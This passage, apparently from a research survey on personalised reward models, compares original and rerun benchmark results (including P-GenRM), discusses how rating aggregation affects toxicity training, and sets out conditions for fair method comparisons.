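Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, ran the same methods again on PersonalRewardBench and added their own. P-GenRM is a language model that works in three stages when it judges two responses:

1. It reads three of the user's past choices and describes what this person probably wants in the current situation.
2. It turns the description into weighted criteria, such as 30% for practical detail and 20% for accuracy.
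3. It scores each response on the criteria and adds up the results.

An optional extra step repeats the scoring, also scores the responses according to the tastes of similar users, and combines the averages.

The table compares the two sets of results for Llama 3.1 8B. The original figures have 95% confidence intervals, and the rerun's have standard errors over five runs.

| Method | Chatbot Arena, original | Chatbot Arena, rerun | PRISM, original | PRISM, rerun |
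|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge without user information | 53.7 ± 4.1% | 56.4 ± 2.2% | 52.8 ± 1.2% | 52.0 ± 0.5% |
| LLM judge with SynthesizeMe | 61.6 ± 4.0% | 61.1 ± 2.0% | 55.2 ± 1.3% | 54.7 ± 0.9% |
| GPO | 56.7 ± 4.1% | 57.9 ± 2.2% | 56.5 ± 1.2% | 57.3 ± 1.1% |
| VPL | 54.9 ± 5.7% | 58.1 ± 2.6% | 58.2 ± 1.8% | 58.3 ± 0.7% |
| PAL | 56.7 ± 5.8% | 57.3 ± 2.5% | 54.2 ± 1.7% | 56.7 ± 1.2% |
| Pooled reward model | 68.3 ± 5.5% | 67.2 ± 2.1% | 64.3 ± 1.7% | 63.3 ± 0.6% |
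| Pooled reward model with SynthesizeMe | 69.7 ± 5.3% | 69.8 ± 2.0% | 62.7 ± 1.7% | 62.8 ± 0.9% |
| P-GenRM | | 72.7 ± 1.9% | | 65.3 ± 0.6% |
| P-GenRM with extra scoring | | 75.9 ± 1.7% | | 68.1 ± 0.7% |

The results agree well. Of the 14 scores that appear in both papers, 11 differ by less than 2 points, and the largest difference is 3.2. In both papers, the pooled model clearly beats GPO, VPL and PAL. The order of those three on Chatbot Arena changes, with VPL last in the original and first in the rerun, but their scores are too close for either order to mean much.

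This rerun succeeded, but it used no data from new people. The Chatbot Arena scores are consistent with a test set of only 284 pairs, or about three for each of the 89 test users. On that set, P-GenRM's lead of 2.9 percentage points over the best earlier method comes to about eight pairs.

The standard errors and the original intervals also measure different things. The standard errors show how much a score changes when Zhang and colleagues rerun the method on the same pairs, but they don't include the error that comes from which people took part. The original intervals do include error from the choice of test pairs. Those for the LLM judges are probably too narrow, though, because the judges' scores are fitted to 568 verdicts, two for each pair, and two verdicts on the same pair are not independent.

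P-GenRM also had help that the other methods didn't. It first learned to imitate evaluations written by OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model. Later in training, it earned a reward when its criteria matched preferences that users had stated or that a language model had inferred for them. Zhang and colleagues also tried nine versions of the extra scoring on the benchmark and highlighted the best. One version, with 16 rounds for the user and 16 similar users, scored no higher than P-GenRM without extra scoring.

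One of the nine versions gives better evidence of personalisation. When P-GenRM used only the tastes of eight similar users, and not the user's own choices, its accuracy fell to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM. If it had learned only to recognise responses that most people like, this change should have made little difference.

### Rating scales, disagreement and training methods

Two comparisons that use the same people can reach different results if they prepare the ratings differently. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five responses to questions about gender on five qualities, such as toxicity and emotional awareness. Each response had about three raters, who gave different ratings 85% of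 the time.

The team then trained seven language models on different versions of the ratings and had GPT-4o mini score the toxicity of their answers. The table shows the average change from the models' scores before this training, so a more negative number means a larger drop in toxicity.

| Choice | Version | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | Five points | −0.242 |
| | Three points | −0.225 |
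| | Two points | −0.198 |
| Handling of disagreement | Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| | Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| | Majority vote | −0.158 |
| | Keep one rater's answer | −0.146 |
| | Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than taking a majority vote did. Training on women's ratings instead of men's changed toxicity by only 0.035. A paper that used majority votes could therefore report a worse result than one that kept every rating, even with the same method and raters.

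Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. Some of the effect may come from the amount of data, since the two-point scale dropped neutral ratings and the unanimous version dropped most responses. Majority voting and averaging both leave one label per response, compared with about three in the full data, but averaging did almost as well as keeping every label. This suggests that majority voting loses more than the number of labels, probably the difference between a mildly and a strongly toxic response.

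The experiment scored models by their average toxicity according to one judge, so it gives little evidence about whether they served different people better. A method could lower that average and still produce particular answers that a group objects to.

Ali and colleagues also compared two training methods on the combined toxicity and emotional awareness ratings. Direct preference optimisation lowered toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by 0.020. GRPO can be sensitive to its settings, as it was in the Meta team's experiments, so the result is good evidence about these two set-ups but weaker evidence about the methods in general.

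### Conditions for a fair comparison

Every method should start from **the same language model**, learn from **the same training pairs**, and handle ties and disagreement in the same way. If a pooled model can also use data from people who made too few choices for personalisation, researchers should report its results with and without that data. The result without it isolates the effect of personalisation, and the result with it shows what a developer could achieve in practice.

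**Equal effort on tuning.** Ryan and colleagues considered three options for each of three parts of GPO's network and ran 30 trials to improve the instructions for SynthesizeMe. They gave PAL only two prototypes, which places every user somewhere on a line between two tastes. The comparison doesn't show whether more prototypes would have helped, though with so little data they might not have. Researchers should give each method the same computing budget for tuning and choose its settings on validation users before looking at the test results.

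**A fair comparison gives each method the same information about the user.** A method that reads a profile and ten past choices has an advantage over one that reads only the choices. Researchers can run each method with every kind of information it accepts, then compare results where the methods had the same information. On PRISM, an LLM judge built on Llama 3.3 70B correctly predicted 54% of choices with or without demographic details, and 58% with examples of the user's past choices. Much of the difference between two methods could therefore come from the information they receive about the user.

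All methods should use the same published splits between known and new users and between learning and test pairs. Every method should receive the same number of choices from new users, unless its purpose is to choose its own questions.

**Strong baselines.** A new method should face at least three simple alternatives, because each tests a different claim.

| Baseline | What a method shows by beating it |
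|---|---|
| A well-trained pooled model | Information about the user helps |
| A separate model for each user, starting from the pooled one | Sharing data between users helps |
| A capable language model with the user's past choices in its prompt | Special training is worth the cost |

The third baseline has to use a model that can learn from examples. Dong and colleagues' prompted model scored about 50% on every dataset, probably because LLaMA-2-7B was too weak for the task, so beating it proved little. Running each personalised method with another user's choices would also help. If its accuracy stays the same, the user's own choices don't explain its lead over the pooled model.

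A fair comparison includes datasets with different levels of disagreement. In Dong and colleagues' results, GPO beat VPL by 7 points on PersonalLLM but lost to it by 11 on P-SOUPS and by 5 on the Reddit summaries. A team that tested on only one dataset could have recommended either method, depending on which dataset it chose. A good set of datasets would include data from both a simulated population with opposed tastes and real people who judged the same responses.

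The set should also include a population where personalisation cannot help. Researchers can make one from any dataset by shuffling the user identifiers among the people who judged each pair. The overall split on every pair stays the same, but the choices under each identifier no longer come from one person. If a method still beats the pooled model on the shuffled data, it has some advantage in the comparison other than knowledge of the user.
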